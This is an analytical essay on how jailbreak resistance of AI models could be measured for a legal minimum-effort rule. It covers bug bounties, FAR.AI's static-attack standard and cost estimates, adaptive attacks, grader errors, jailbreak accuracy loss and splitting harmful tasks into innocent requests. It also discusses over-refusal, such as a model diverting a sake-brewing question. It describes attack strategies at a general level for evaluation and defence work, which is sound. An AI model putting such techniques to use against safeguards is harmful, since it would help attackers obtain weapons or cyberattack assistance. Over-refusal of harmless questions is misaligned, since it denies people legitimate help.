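Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that a bounty produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, the bounty was public, and participants attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes corresponds to "on the order of 1,000 hours". They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, and both tasks were among the simpler ones in the set.

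Fable 5 itself was the target of a smaller private bounty, which had received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. If each submission took as long as an attempt in the public bounty, all 2,000 took only about 20 hours. Within days of the launch, researchers reported the jailbreak that led to the model's temporary suspension.

Anthropic lists several reasons for caution about the bounties. Participants couldn't connect their own programs directly to the model, so they couldn't automate attacks on a large scale. When a classifier blocked them, they couldn't go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Identity checks also limited the number of people in the private bounty. A real attacker might face none of these restrictions, except perhaps the identity checks.

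The safeguards cover most of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, whereas the January version covered only a few weapons questions. Anthropic says they trigger in under 5% of sessions, in which case the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. That figure isn't directly comparable with the January version's 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and some of the triggers are presumably correct. But it does suggest that the broader safeguards inconvenience customers a good deal more.

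Anthropic also says it expects the cyber safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is close to a self-imposed minimum-effort rule. Anthropic specifies the type of attacker and the unit of time, but not how many days, how many experts, or what chance of success is acceptable. AISI's testers had a partial jailbreak after two to three days, so whether the safeguards met the expectation depends on those missing details.

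### What finding nothing can prove

A long search that finds no universal jailbreaks puts an upper limit on how easy the safeguards could be to break. The simplest assumption for calculating that limit is that universal jailbreaks turn up at random, at a constant average rate of one per *m* hours of work. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then e^(−*T*/*m*).

Anthropic's attackers found none in about 1,700 hours. To get a 95% bound, take the value of *m* at which such a long failure would have only a 5% chance of happening:

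e^(−1700/*m*) = 0.05, so *m* = 1700 / ln 20 ≈ 567 hours

The average time to find something is at least about 567 hours, a third of the time spent searching, because with any shorter average the attackers would have had more than a 95% chance of finding something. The chance that one attacker succeeds within 40 hours is therefore at most 1 − e^(−40/567), or about 7%. For the pair of attackers in the invented rule, the chance is again at most about 13%, so the January defences would pass a 10% limit only if the rule assumed a single attacker.

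The same calculation gives quite different limits for Anthropic's other searches:

| Search with no universal jailbreak | Hours | Lower bound on average time to a find | Highest chance of a find in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 4,720 | 1,576 hours | 2.5% |
| January 2026 version | 1,700 | 567 hours | 7% |
| Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8 | 1,000 | 334 hours | 11% |
| Fable 5 itself | about 20 | 7 hours | nearly 100% |

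The last row doesn't mean that Fable 5 was easy to break. Twenty hours is simply too short a search to rule it out.

The result for the January version also depends on what "universal" means. Anthropic reports no universal jailbreaks because no attack answered all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak in a footnote as one that works on a majority of the target questions, and the single high-risk attack worked on at least six of the eight. By that definition, the attackers seem to have found one. With one find in 1,700 hours, the lower bound on the average time falls from 567 hours to about 358, and the upper bound on the chance of success in 40 hours rises from 7% to about 11%. Under FAR.AI's cut-off of more than three quarters, the attack would count if it answered seven questions but not if it answered six, so one answer could decide whether a developer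 meets a 10% limit.

AISI's timings look much less precise when treated the same way, because each rests on a single success. If one attacker finds a jailbreak after 7 hours, the 95% interval for the average time runs from about 2 hours to about 280. For the ratio between AISI's two models, the interval runs from just above 1 to about 1,600, so the 40-fold rise is barely distinguishable from no change. This treatment is too harsh on AISI because it assumes random search, and in the first test AISI's expert applied an attack that already existed. The second model required a new attack, which is better evidence of progress.

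### Why the constant rate is wrong

The calculation treats every hour as equally likely to produce a jailbreak, but bounty hunters differ enormously in skill. Suppose that only a tenth of the 1,700 hours came from people as good as AISI's experts, and that everyone else had no real chance. The skilled people would then have spent 170 hours without success, so their average time to find a jailbreak could be as short as about 57 hours. The chance that one of them would succeed within 40 hours could be as high as 51%, instead of 7%.

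Anthropic's two-stage system shows that this is a practical problem. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak. At the January bounty's pace of about 114 attempts an hour, that is roughly 5,000 hours of work, enough to put the average time to find one above 1,600 hours. But Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The 1,600-hour bound may have been correct for the people who took part in the bounty, but it would have misled a regulator who was worried about experts.

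A bounty may also lose its best attackers as it goes on, because somebody who doesn't expect to win the prize has good reason to work on something else. Anthropic changed its private Fable 5 bounty to hourly pay to keep participants engaged in such a difficult task. Hourly pay also gives the developer a record of who worked and for how long, which a legal test would need.

Attackers also learn as they work. They study how the classifiers respond and build on what nearly worked, so they are usually more likely to succeed in the fortieth hour than in the first. To take an extreme case, suppose that every attacker succeeds after exactly 30 hours. If 100 people in a bounty each gave up after 17 hours, the bounty would record 1,700 hours and no successes, and the calculation would put the average time to success above 567 hours. The 2025 bounty might have come closer to this than its total suggests.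 Its 4,720 hours average about 12 for each of the 405 people invited, or 23 if only half took part. The successful attacks in the later bounties took 27 hours or more on average. Some people in the 2025 bounty surely worked much longer than the average, but a rule about what a team can do in 40 hours needs evidence from teams that worked for 40 hours.

A new attack method can make the hours recorded in earlier tests irrelevant. CNAS reports that automated attack methods published in 2026 made jailbreaks easier to find. The 95% confidence in the calculation covers only the risk that the attackers were unlucky with the methods they had, not the risk that someone would later devise a new one. Davies says his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress, and he expects this to continue.

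New attack methods don't always succeed quickly. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside firms that tested Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8, applied an automated method for about five days and found no universal jailbreak, although it got some answers to single questions. A test result used to meet a legal minimum would still need an expiry date, or a requirement to repeat the test when someone publishes a substantially better attack.

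Developers can also delay attackers by changing their safeguards. Trajectory Labs had found a way to make an earlier version of the protected model exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. When Anthropic changed the safeguards for the launch, Trajectory Labs needed five more days to get its attack working again. A developer that updated its safeguards every few days might therefore keep an attacker of that skill busy much of the time, even though no single version would last 40 hours against a determined team. The developer would get no credit for this under a rule that required testing only one fixed version.

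## Measuring in dollars: FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards

The number of hours it takes to defeat a model's safeguards depends heavily on who does the testing. FAR.AI has tried measuring in dollars instead. In July 2026 it ran the same prepared attacks against leading models from four companies and estimated what an attacker would pay in usage fees to find a universal jailbreak. Its main estimates were about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

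### A floor made of known attacks

FAR.AI published these prices together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, the set of easily available attacks that models ought to withstand. The standard applies to requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Version 1.0 covers only static attacks, which the attacker doesn't adjust to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each one needs its own search against the live model, and repeating that search across the whole test would have cost too much.

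FAR.AI claims that a model that fails the standard has safeguards behind the state of the art, while a model that passes may still be insecure. The claim about failing is hard to dispute, because other companies already sell models that withstand the same attacks. GPT-5.5 shows why a pass is weaker evidence. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, but AISI had found one before OpenAI updated the safeguards. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, estimates that a determined expert could still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but would need weeks to do it.

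A static test can also rank models wrongly. Cisco attacked 15 commercial models with fixed single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker adapted, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from low single digits to nearly 25%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on the fixed prompts but had the lowest rate against adaptive attackers, about 8%. Cisco's prompts differ from FAR.AI's, but the result suggests that a minimum based on a static test could fail a model that resists more realistic attackers well.

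### How FAR.AI tests a model

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public research, code and forums. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, and the other 44 modify it or follow it up. The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

The size of the pool would help a regulator. If a developer patched only those 1,500 combinations, a fresh random draw of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none of them, so the developer would have to defend against the building blocks themselves, as FAR.AI wants.

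The attacks must obtain answers to 360 prohibited requests, 72 in each of five domains (radiological and nuclear weapons share one). Half of the requests openly state a harmful purpose, and the rest are technical requests whose answers have little legitimate use. Two outside specialists rated each technical request. The specialists agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where legitimate industrial work can require the same information.

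Before using any jailbreaks, FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests to every model ten times in plain form. Fable 5 never complied. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at least once with one request, and Grok 4.5 with 15. A rule that only required a high refusal rate would have treated Gemini and Fable 5 as almost equally safe, although FAR.AI later found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for Fable 5.

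The jailbreak test has three stages, which save money by discarding weak attacks early:

1. Each combination faces eight requests per domain and has to succeed on at least four.
2. If it does, it faces 24 new requests from that domain and has to succeed on at least half.
3. If it passes again, it faces all 72 requests and has to succeed on at least 54, or 75%.

A combination that passes all three stages in any one domain counts as a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues sometimes write "at least 75%" and sometimes "greater than 75%". A statute would have to specify one, because an attack that succeeds on exactly 54 requests is universal only under the first.

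FAR.AI mostly tested models at high reasoning settings, which make a model work through a problem at length before answering. This usually makes jailbreaks harder, but an attacker can pick the weakest setting a developer sells. Cisco found that turning reasoning on roughly halved the 88% success rate of adaptive attacks on an earlier model, Grok 4.1 Fast. A legal test should therefore cover the weakest setting offered.

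The test also has no equivalent of the adult test for medicine bottles. Fable 5's filters blocked all 360 plain requests before the model could answer, but FAR.AI didn't include harmless requests to see how many of those the filters would also block. Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it classed the question as biology and passed him to an older model.

### What the grader misses

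Another AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, grades the answers. It checks whether each answer complies with the request, stays on the subject and contains at least half the harmful details on a prepared list. Checking only how an answer begins isn't enough, because a model may sound cooperative and then give only safe advice.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand to check the grader. The grader missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted as successful 2.3% of the answers the team had judged harmless or unhelpful to the attacker. Most of its errors therefore make safeguards look stronger than they are.

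Because the grader misses some successes, an attack has to work on more than 75% of requests to reach the 75% cut-off. If the misses are spread evenly across attacks, it has to work on about 98%. In biology, where the grader missed a third of successes, an attack that worked every time would score only about 67% on average and would usually fall below the cut-off.

This makes the biology results less reassuring. The grader can detect a universal jailbreak in biology, since FAR.AI recorded ten for the older Grok 4.3, and it probably misses fewer answers when an attack works very well. But it could have missed weaker jailbreaks. Misses are a less likely explanation for the clean results of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the labellers found no successful jailbreak among 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models by the same two companies.

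Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, which would matter if jailbreaking made a model less capable.

### From attempts to dollars

FAR.AI calculates its prices in two ways. It got the averages of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini, so the searches cost about $3,650 and $5,000.

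However, an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak. For prices in individual domains, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what it would cost to find and confirm just one:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

**Price per attempt** is what the developer charges for one request and its answer. It depends on the length of both and on the model's price list.

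**Attempts per candidate** depends on how the attacker tests each candidate combination. The formula assumes that the attacker tries each one on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than four. A combination that survives gets 95 more requests. Timm and colleagues chose the total of 103 because it is enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the lower rate and an 80% chance of detecting the higher. If 4% of combinations survive the first check, the average is 8 + 0.04 × 95 = 11.8 attempts.

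**Candidates tried** is the size of the pool divided by the number of candidates expected to pass both checks. If ten in 1,000 would pass, the attacker tries about 100. Borderline candidates count for less than one each because they may fail a check. For example, the formula gives a candidate that worked on exactly 75% of requests slightly more than a one-in-three chance of passing the longer check.

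**The redundancy factor** raises the cost when the successful candidates resemble one another. The formula compares the building blocks of each pair, ignoring any that every candidate shares. Suppose there are ten equally good jailbreaks and each pair has a third of its combined blocks in common. The formula counts them as 2.5 distinct jailbreaks and multiplies the cost by four. If no pair had any of these blocks in common, the factor would be one.

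With invented figures of $0.05 an attempt, 11.8 attempts per candidate, 100 candidates and a redundancy factor of 2, the calculation is:

$0.05 × 11.8 × 100 × 2 = $118

The last factor is hard to justify as part of a price, because Timm and colleagues' attacker tries candidates in random order. They argue that ten versions of one jailbreak are harder to find than ten scattered ones, but if ten in 1,000 candidates work, each draw has the same chance of success whether or not the ten are similar. The attacker in the example should expect to pay $59. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten versions with one patch, so a regulator would do better to report it separately.

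### What the models cost to break

The formula gives these prices for a random search:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

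All of Grok's prices in the table are higher than the $58 headline figure. The gap is wider for cyber requests alone, where *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok at $24, compared with $206 in the table. The lower figure is an average that counts every near-duplicate as a separate find, whereas the formula discounts overlapping and borderline finds. If a law required a model to cost at least $100 to break, Grok would fail on the $58 average but pass in every domain on the formula.

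FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, although the launch post also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain. Gleave says biology safeguards are stronger because companies started there, their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and biology has a clearer boundary between harmless and dangerous requests. He also says safeguards need about a year of work before they are ready for use. If he is right, Google and SpaceXAI can already build safeguards that pass this test but haven't yet extended them to the other domains. A legal minimum could lead them to do so sooner.

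Safeguards can also get worse between versions. Under random search, FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3, despite the improvement in biology. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, from the security vendor F5 Labs, reports a similar decline on a separate security index, where Grok 4.5 scored 45.20 in August 2026, the lowest on the index, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3. A legal test of one version would therefore be poor evidence about the next version's safeguards.

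FAR.AI sent its full findings to all four companies before publication, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* (2026). Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that nobody should read the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. Anthropic attributed its results to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI didn't respond to WIRED.

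Shah has a point, since FAR.AI gives every request in a domain equal weight. An attack could fail on the 18 most dangerous of the 72 requests and still count as universal. But equal weighting doesn't explain why Gemini had hundreds of universal jailbreaks and two competitors had none on the same requests. Gleave says developers also disagree about severity. When FAR.AI reported universal jailbreaks it considered serious, one company said fixing them was not on its roadmap, while another gave similar findings its highest priority.

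### Random search and expert search

The prices above assume that the attacker picks combinations at random. FAR.AI's red-teamer did far better by choosing them:

| Model | Random combinations that worked | Expert-chosen combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |

For each combination tried, the expert succeeded about 12 times as often on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. Timm and colleagues describe the difference as roughly tenfold, but they compare totals, and the expert had half as many tries.

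A random searcher would need to try about 16 combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok, and about 56 for Gemini. Someone drawing from the expert's list would need about 1.3 for Grok and 2.2 for Gemini. At the invented price of $0.05 per attempt, trying 1.3 combinations on 103 requests each would cost about $7 in total. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to a particular model or domain, so a tailored list might do even better.

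No single price can therefore describe how hard a model's safeguards are to defeat. Usage fees fall as the attacker's skill rises, and eventually they are trivial compared with the value of the expert's time. If a rule counted only usage fees, attacks by more expensive experts would look cheaper. To price an expert attack, a drafter would have to add wages, which brings back the problem of measuring hours.

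Random search is still useful for finding weak spots. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, it succeeded most often in nearly the same combinations as the expert (a rank correlation of 0.93). A regulator with little money could run a random search first, then pay experts to examine the domains where it succeeds. FAR.AI can't show that this works for models on which random search finds nothing.

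### A dollar figure as a legal minimum

The ">$14,200" entries mostly reflect the size of the test. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share of the whole pool that works could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. An attacker might then need only about 334 tries on average. FAR.AI converts that limit into dollars and reports the same amount for all 12 cells where no combination worked, including Grok's and Gemini's in biology. Readers therefore can't tell from this amount whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

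With the same safeguards, a test ten times as large that found nothing would support a bound of about $142,000. So if a law set the minimum at $100,000, FAR.AI would need to try about 7,000 random combinations without finding one that works. A developer that could afford more testing could support a higher bound.

The bound also applies only to random search from FAR.AI's pool. At a made-up rate of $500 an hour, AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 would cost $3,000, about a fifth of $14,200. A "more than" price can therefore be badly misleading if a law applies it to attacks in general, because adaptive attackers may spend much less.

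Even where FAR.AI did find jailbreaks, its prices depend on assumptions about how the attacker tests them. Gemini's median price across the five domains is $393 if the attacker first tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, $667 with 20 requests, and about $3,300 with no first check. Under a $500 minimum, Gemini would fail in the first case and pass in the other two. A regulator should use the lowest price, because a sensible attacker would choose the cheapest method. Here, that is a first check of three requests, which lowers the price to $285.

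Raising the cut-off for a universal jailbreak lowers FAR.AI's estimated cost, even though it should make one harder to find. This is partly because the formula then requires fewer requests to confirm success. The models stayed in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried. Like AISI's measure in hours, the method is more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how much a real attacker would spend.

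Usage fees also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If the model in the $118 example faced a $100 minimum, a 20% price cut would reduce its measured cost to $94.40 and make the model illegal to sell. A developer below the minimum could comply by raising its prices. A regulator could avoid both problems by fixing a standard price per attempt or by measuring computation instead of dollars.

FAR.AI assumes that the attacker already has its software, so the price excludes the work of building it. An attacker without a copy would have to spend more. FAR.AI warns that its figures are a rough measure of difficulty, not market prices for jailbreaks.

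The formula also excludes the cost of losing accounts. Gleave considers bans weak at present because resellers make new accounts cheap, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit. If a developer banned attackers after 50 attempts and kept a $100 deposit from each banned account, the losses could far exceed the usage fees. Without the redundancy factor, the search in the invented example takes 1,180 attempts, so the attacker would need 24 accounts and would lose up to $2,400 in deposits, compared with $59 in usage fees. Counting these losses in a legal price would reward developers for catching attackers, although resellers might find ways to reduce the cost by sharing accounts.

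The pass-or-fail test behind the standard looks more useful for a law than the price does. A regulator could draw 1,000 new combinations, commission another 500 from experts, and require that none be a universal jailbreak. That would avoid arguments about usage fees, and two of the four models tested in July would have a good chance of passing. The regulator would still need a separate test for adaptive attacks and a limit on over-refusal.

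It would also have to test often. FAR.AI says it will update the leaderboard with each major release, but models change quickly. An undated later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* scores Grok 4.7 at 93.31, more than double Grok 4.5's score. By December 2026, Gray Swan had launched a public tracker that covered newer models from all four companies, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weakened under sustained pressure, a weakness that FAR.AI's static test isn't designed to detect.

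## Where jailbreak tests give the wrong answer

A minimum-effort rule would compare a test result with a number in the law, so an error in the test could allow a model with weak safeguards onto the market or keep one with strong safeguards off it. FAR.AI's reliance on static attacks is one known source of error, and researchers have found several others that make safeguards look harder or easier to defeat than they are.

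### Attacks that don't adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They picked a method for each defence, adjusted it to how the defence responded, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Only two of these defences mainly target jailbreaks. One adds an optimised warning to the model's instructions, and the adaptive attack beat it 98% of the time. The other trains the model on examples of attacks, and the attack beat it every time. The remaining ten mainly target prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to turn the model against its user. The most resistant of the four filters in this group failed 71% of the time.

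Knowing how a defence worked also raised the success rate of one automated attack, from 76% with no information about the defence to 95% with its published description and code. If a rule describes the attacker that safeguards must withstand, it should therefore specify how much that attacker knows about the safeguards, as the Common Criteria do when they score knowledge of the product.

A test that uses only automated attacks could overstate how hard a model is to break. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest in which more than 500 participants collectively broke every scenario they were given. An automated search broke 69% of a selected subset of those scenarios.

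However, these results don't show how long any of the 12 defences would last. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours. But a minimum-effort rule is based on the view that some attackers can't get a day on a cluster, so a defence that takes that long to defeat may be worth requiring.

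Adaptive attacks also work on safeguards that companies have deployed. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's classifiers, using 25 harmful biology prompts. One of them, an automated adaptive attack that Davies and colleagues had published, got between 92% and 100% of the prompts past the classifiers, depending on the model. Most of the other 27 got almost nothing past them. A tester who had only those would have concluded that the classifiers were nearly unbreakable.

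Static attacks are still worth running first, because they take little effort and any attacker could use the ones that work. A legal test would then need a timed attack by people who know how the safeguards are designed and can change their approach as they go.

### Equal success rates, unequal work

A success rate can hide large differences in the work an attack takes, such as the tenfold difference between the two models in the defamatory-article example. To show these differences, Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the computation an attack uses at every step, then plot a "risk-compute curve" of the share of requests broken against the average computation spent so far. The curve also gives a single figure for comparing models, the computation needed to break half of the requests, which is infinite if the attack never breaks half.

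The tenfold difference is hypothetical, but the measurements include a 3.5-fold difference, approximately, in the computation needed to break two models. With ten tries, one attack broke 100% of requests on the untuned version of Tulu 3, which has 8 billion parameters, and 97% on a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. Breaking half of the requests took 11.2 trillion operations on Tulu and 38.9 trillion on Qwen.

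Which of two models is easier to break can also change with the attacker's budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had extra safety training. Under one attack, the safety-trained version was easier to break on a small budget and harder to break on a large one. Under another attack, which needs access to the model's parameters, the safety-trained version was easier to break at every budget. That attack's success rate within ten tries was 67% against the safety-trained version and 36% against the ordinary one. A regulator that tested with one attack at one budget could therefore rank either model as safer, depending on the attack and budget it chose.

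Computation can also misstate the effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards. Each query to a larger model takes more computation, however weak its safeguards are. The largest Qwen2.5 model in the study is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so size alone may explain much of the 20-fold increase in computation between them. The count also includes the computation used to grade the answers with another model, though a real attacker can just read them. Based on the model sizes and text lengths in the paper, grading an answer takes roughly 6 to 14 times as much computation as writing it with a 7-billion-parameter model. A legal measure should probably leave out grading and report the number of queries alongside the computation.

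Attackers may also do some of their work where the developer can't see it. Attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which anyone can download, also succeeded on 15% of requests to the larger Qwen3-8B. If testers count only the effort they spend on the model under test, they will miss this preparation.

### Graders that miscount

Every success rate depends on how the tester decides whether an attack worked. The easiest way is to search the answer for stock refusals such as "I can't help with that" and count everything else as a success. This counts a friendly but useless answer as a successful attack, and it can count a full answer that opens with an apology as a refusal. Rubric grading, which FAR.AI's grader uses, instead checks the answer against a list of things a useful answer would contain.

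Rubrics and other model-based methods avoid the crudest mistakes but still make others. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several automated graders with human labels. A language model that gave a yes-or-no verdict got the overall success rate wrong by 11.7 percentage points. Llama Guard, a model built to classify unsafe text, was off by 8.3 points. A panel of models that examined different aspects of each answer was off by only 0.3 points, but it took 47 times as long as Llama Guard and processed 18 times as much text. Many of the mistakes came from relying on superficial cues, such as the word "sure", or from misjudging harmful content inside a story.

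An error of 11.7 points could push a universal jailbreak below the cut-off, as with FAR.AI's grader. Using human graders wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because they also disagree with each other. Xu and colleagues put agreement between human graders at 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

Automated attacks make jailbreak tests harder to grade. An attack that is refined to raise the grader's score may end up producing answers that score well but are of no use to anyone. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. A legal test would also need people to check a sample of the attacks recorded as failures, because the grader may have missed some successes.

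### Jailbroken answers can be worse than normal ones

An answer can pass a rubric and still be wrong. Checking this for a weapons question takes a specialist, and may be impossible without trying the instructions. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in maths and biology. They then used eight jailbreaks to get the models to answer anyway, and marked the results. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

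tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered. If a model normally gets 90% right and a jailbroken version gets 45%, the tax is 50%, because accuracy fell by half.

Some jailbreaks barely reduced the model's accuracy, while the worst reduced its accuracy in maths by 92%. In another test, Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to sound criminal, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. Some jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. A test that only checked for refusals would have counted those jailbreaks as almost completely successful.

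If jailbreaks reliably made models much less accurate, safeguards would protect people even after someone had broken them. Nikolić and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama 3.1 lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. A year later, Zhu and colleagues found that Anthropic's stronger models lost less. Across five sets of biology questions, jailbroken Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length.

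The two studies used different kinds of jailbreak, which may explain the disagreement. Most of the jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues tested disguise the text of the question, and stronger models are better at reading through the disguise. The most damaging jailbreaks in the earlier study had another model rewrite the prompt. If the rewriting lost or confused part of the question, a stronger model couldn't recover it.

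The loss of accuracy was also smallest for the attack that regulators should worry about most. Opus 4.6 lost about 2% of its accuracy under the automated attack that got past nearly all of Anthropic's classifiers. Some complicated disguises got past the classifiers at least half the time, but the model lost roughly a third of its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers not rely on worse answers when they argue that a model is safe. AISI's finding that its jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's supports this recommendation.

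Longer tasks may be an exception. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues that required the model to carry out a series of actions, a selection of jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Their main results come from harmless multiple-choice questions and one company's models, so they may not apply to an attacker who wants a model to run a whole cyberattack. A tester could check by running each successful jailbreak on harmless tasks of the same type and reporting how much performance drops.

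### Harm split across innocent requests

All of these tests check for a prohibited answer, but an attacker may not need one. They can divide a harmful project into questions that each look innocent, then combine the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and interview answers, which models provide to honest applicants every day.

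To measure the problem, Brown and colleagues needed questions that safe models refuse and weak models can't answer. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that Claude refused, that two weaker models usually got wrong, and on which several strong models without much safety training agreed on the answer. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. When a small, freely available model split up each question and combined GPT-5's replies, the score rose to 50.6%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly, ordinary jailbreaks worked better than splitting. Splitting seems to matter most for models that are best at refusing, so a jailbreak test that ignored it would be most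 misleading about the models that do best on it.

Some of the 50.6% could come from guessing, because the questions are multiple-choice. Brown and colleagues started from a set with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25% if they kept that format. They define uplift as the attacker's score with the strong model minus the score with the weak model alone. The weak models scored close to guessing, so GPT-5 gave an uplift of about 25 percentage points, not 50.

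The hypothetical 40-hour rule would miss an attacker who splits a prohibited project into parts, because it tests only for a universal jailbreak, which this attacker doesn't need. A tester could instead give attackers a complete harmless project that resembles a prohibited one, let them divide it however they like, and subtract what they can achieve with a weaker model from what they achieve with the model being tested. The developer would have to treat the harmless project as prohibited during the test.

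Brown and colleagues suggest judging a customer's requests together over time instead of one by one. They report promising results, although an attacker can spread requests over several accounts. A legal test that exempted testers' accounts from monitoring would leave out the defence most likely to detect a harmful request split into parts.

### Safeguards that pass by refusing too much

A developer could respond to split requests by blocking the innocent-looking questions too. The model would then do better on every test described so far but be useless to biologists. Xu and colleagues note that a defence can score as robust by always giving safe but uninformative answers.

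One study checked five defences for side effects by measuring performance on tasks such as arithmetic, logic and calculus, and found that most had little effect. But these subjects are far from anything a safeguard should block, so a filter could refuse every question about viruses without lowering the score.

A tester can pair each prohibited request with a harmless one that uses similar words on the same subject, which is the closest equivalent to the adult test for medicine bottles. Suppose one model refuses 98% of the prohibited requests and 40% of the harmless ones, while another refuses 95% and 3%. The first model scores slightly better if the tester counts only the prohibited requests, but it is far less useful to a working scientist. SecureBio's BioTIER already includes both kinds of request, and a regulator could set a limit for each.

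Even with pairing, the regulator would have to decide where to set the limits. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful prompt injections looked so ordinary that filters couldn't have caught them without blocking considerably more legitimate text. For attacks like these, raising the minimum effort directly increases over-refusal, and the regulator would have to decide how much of it to accept.

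### Tests that developers have already seen

Once a test is public, developers can train their models to pass it. They may do so by accident, because the questions spread across the web and end up in training data. One of the 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study had been trained on examples of attacks. It let through only 2% of the attacks in a public test set, but 96% of adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues say that defences with near-perfect scores on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

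Models can score well on a public test for reasons other than having been trained on it. Xu and colleagues found that newer models resisted attacks much better on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests published in early 2024. They ran two more experiments to check whether the models had been trained on those requests, and concluded that this couldn't explain all of the improvement.

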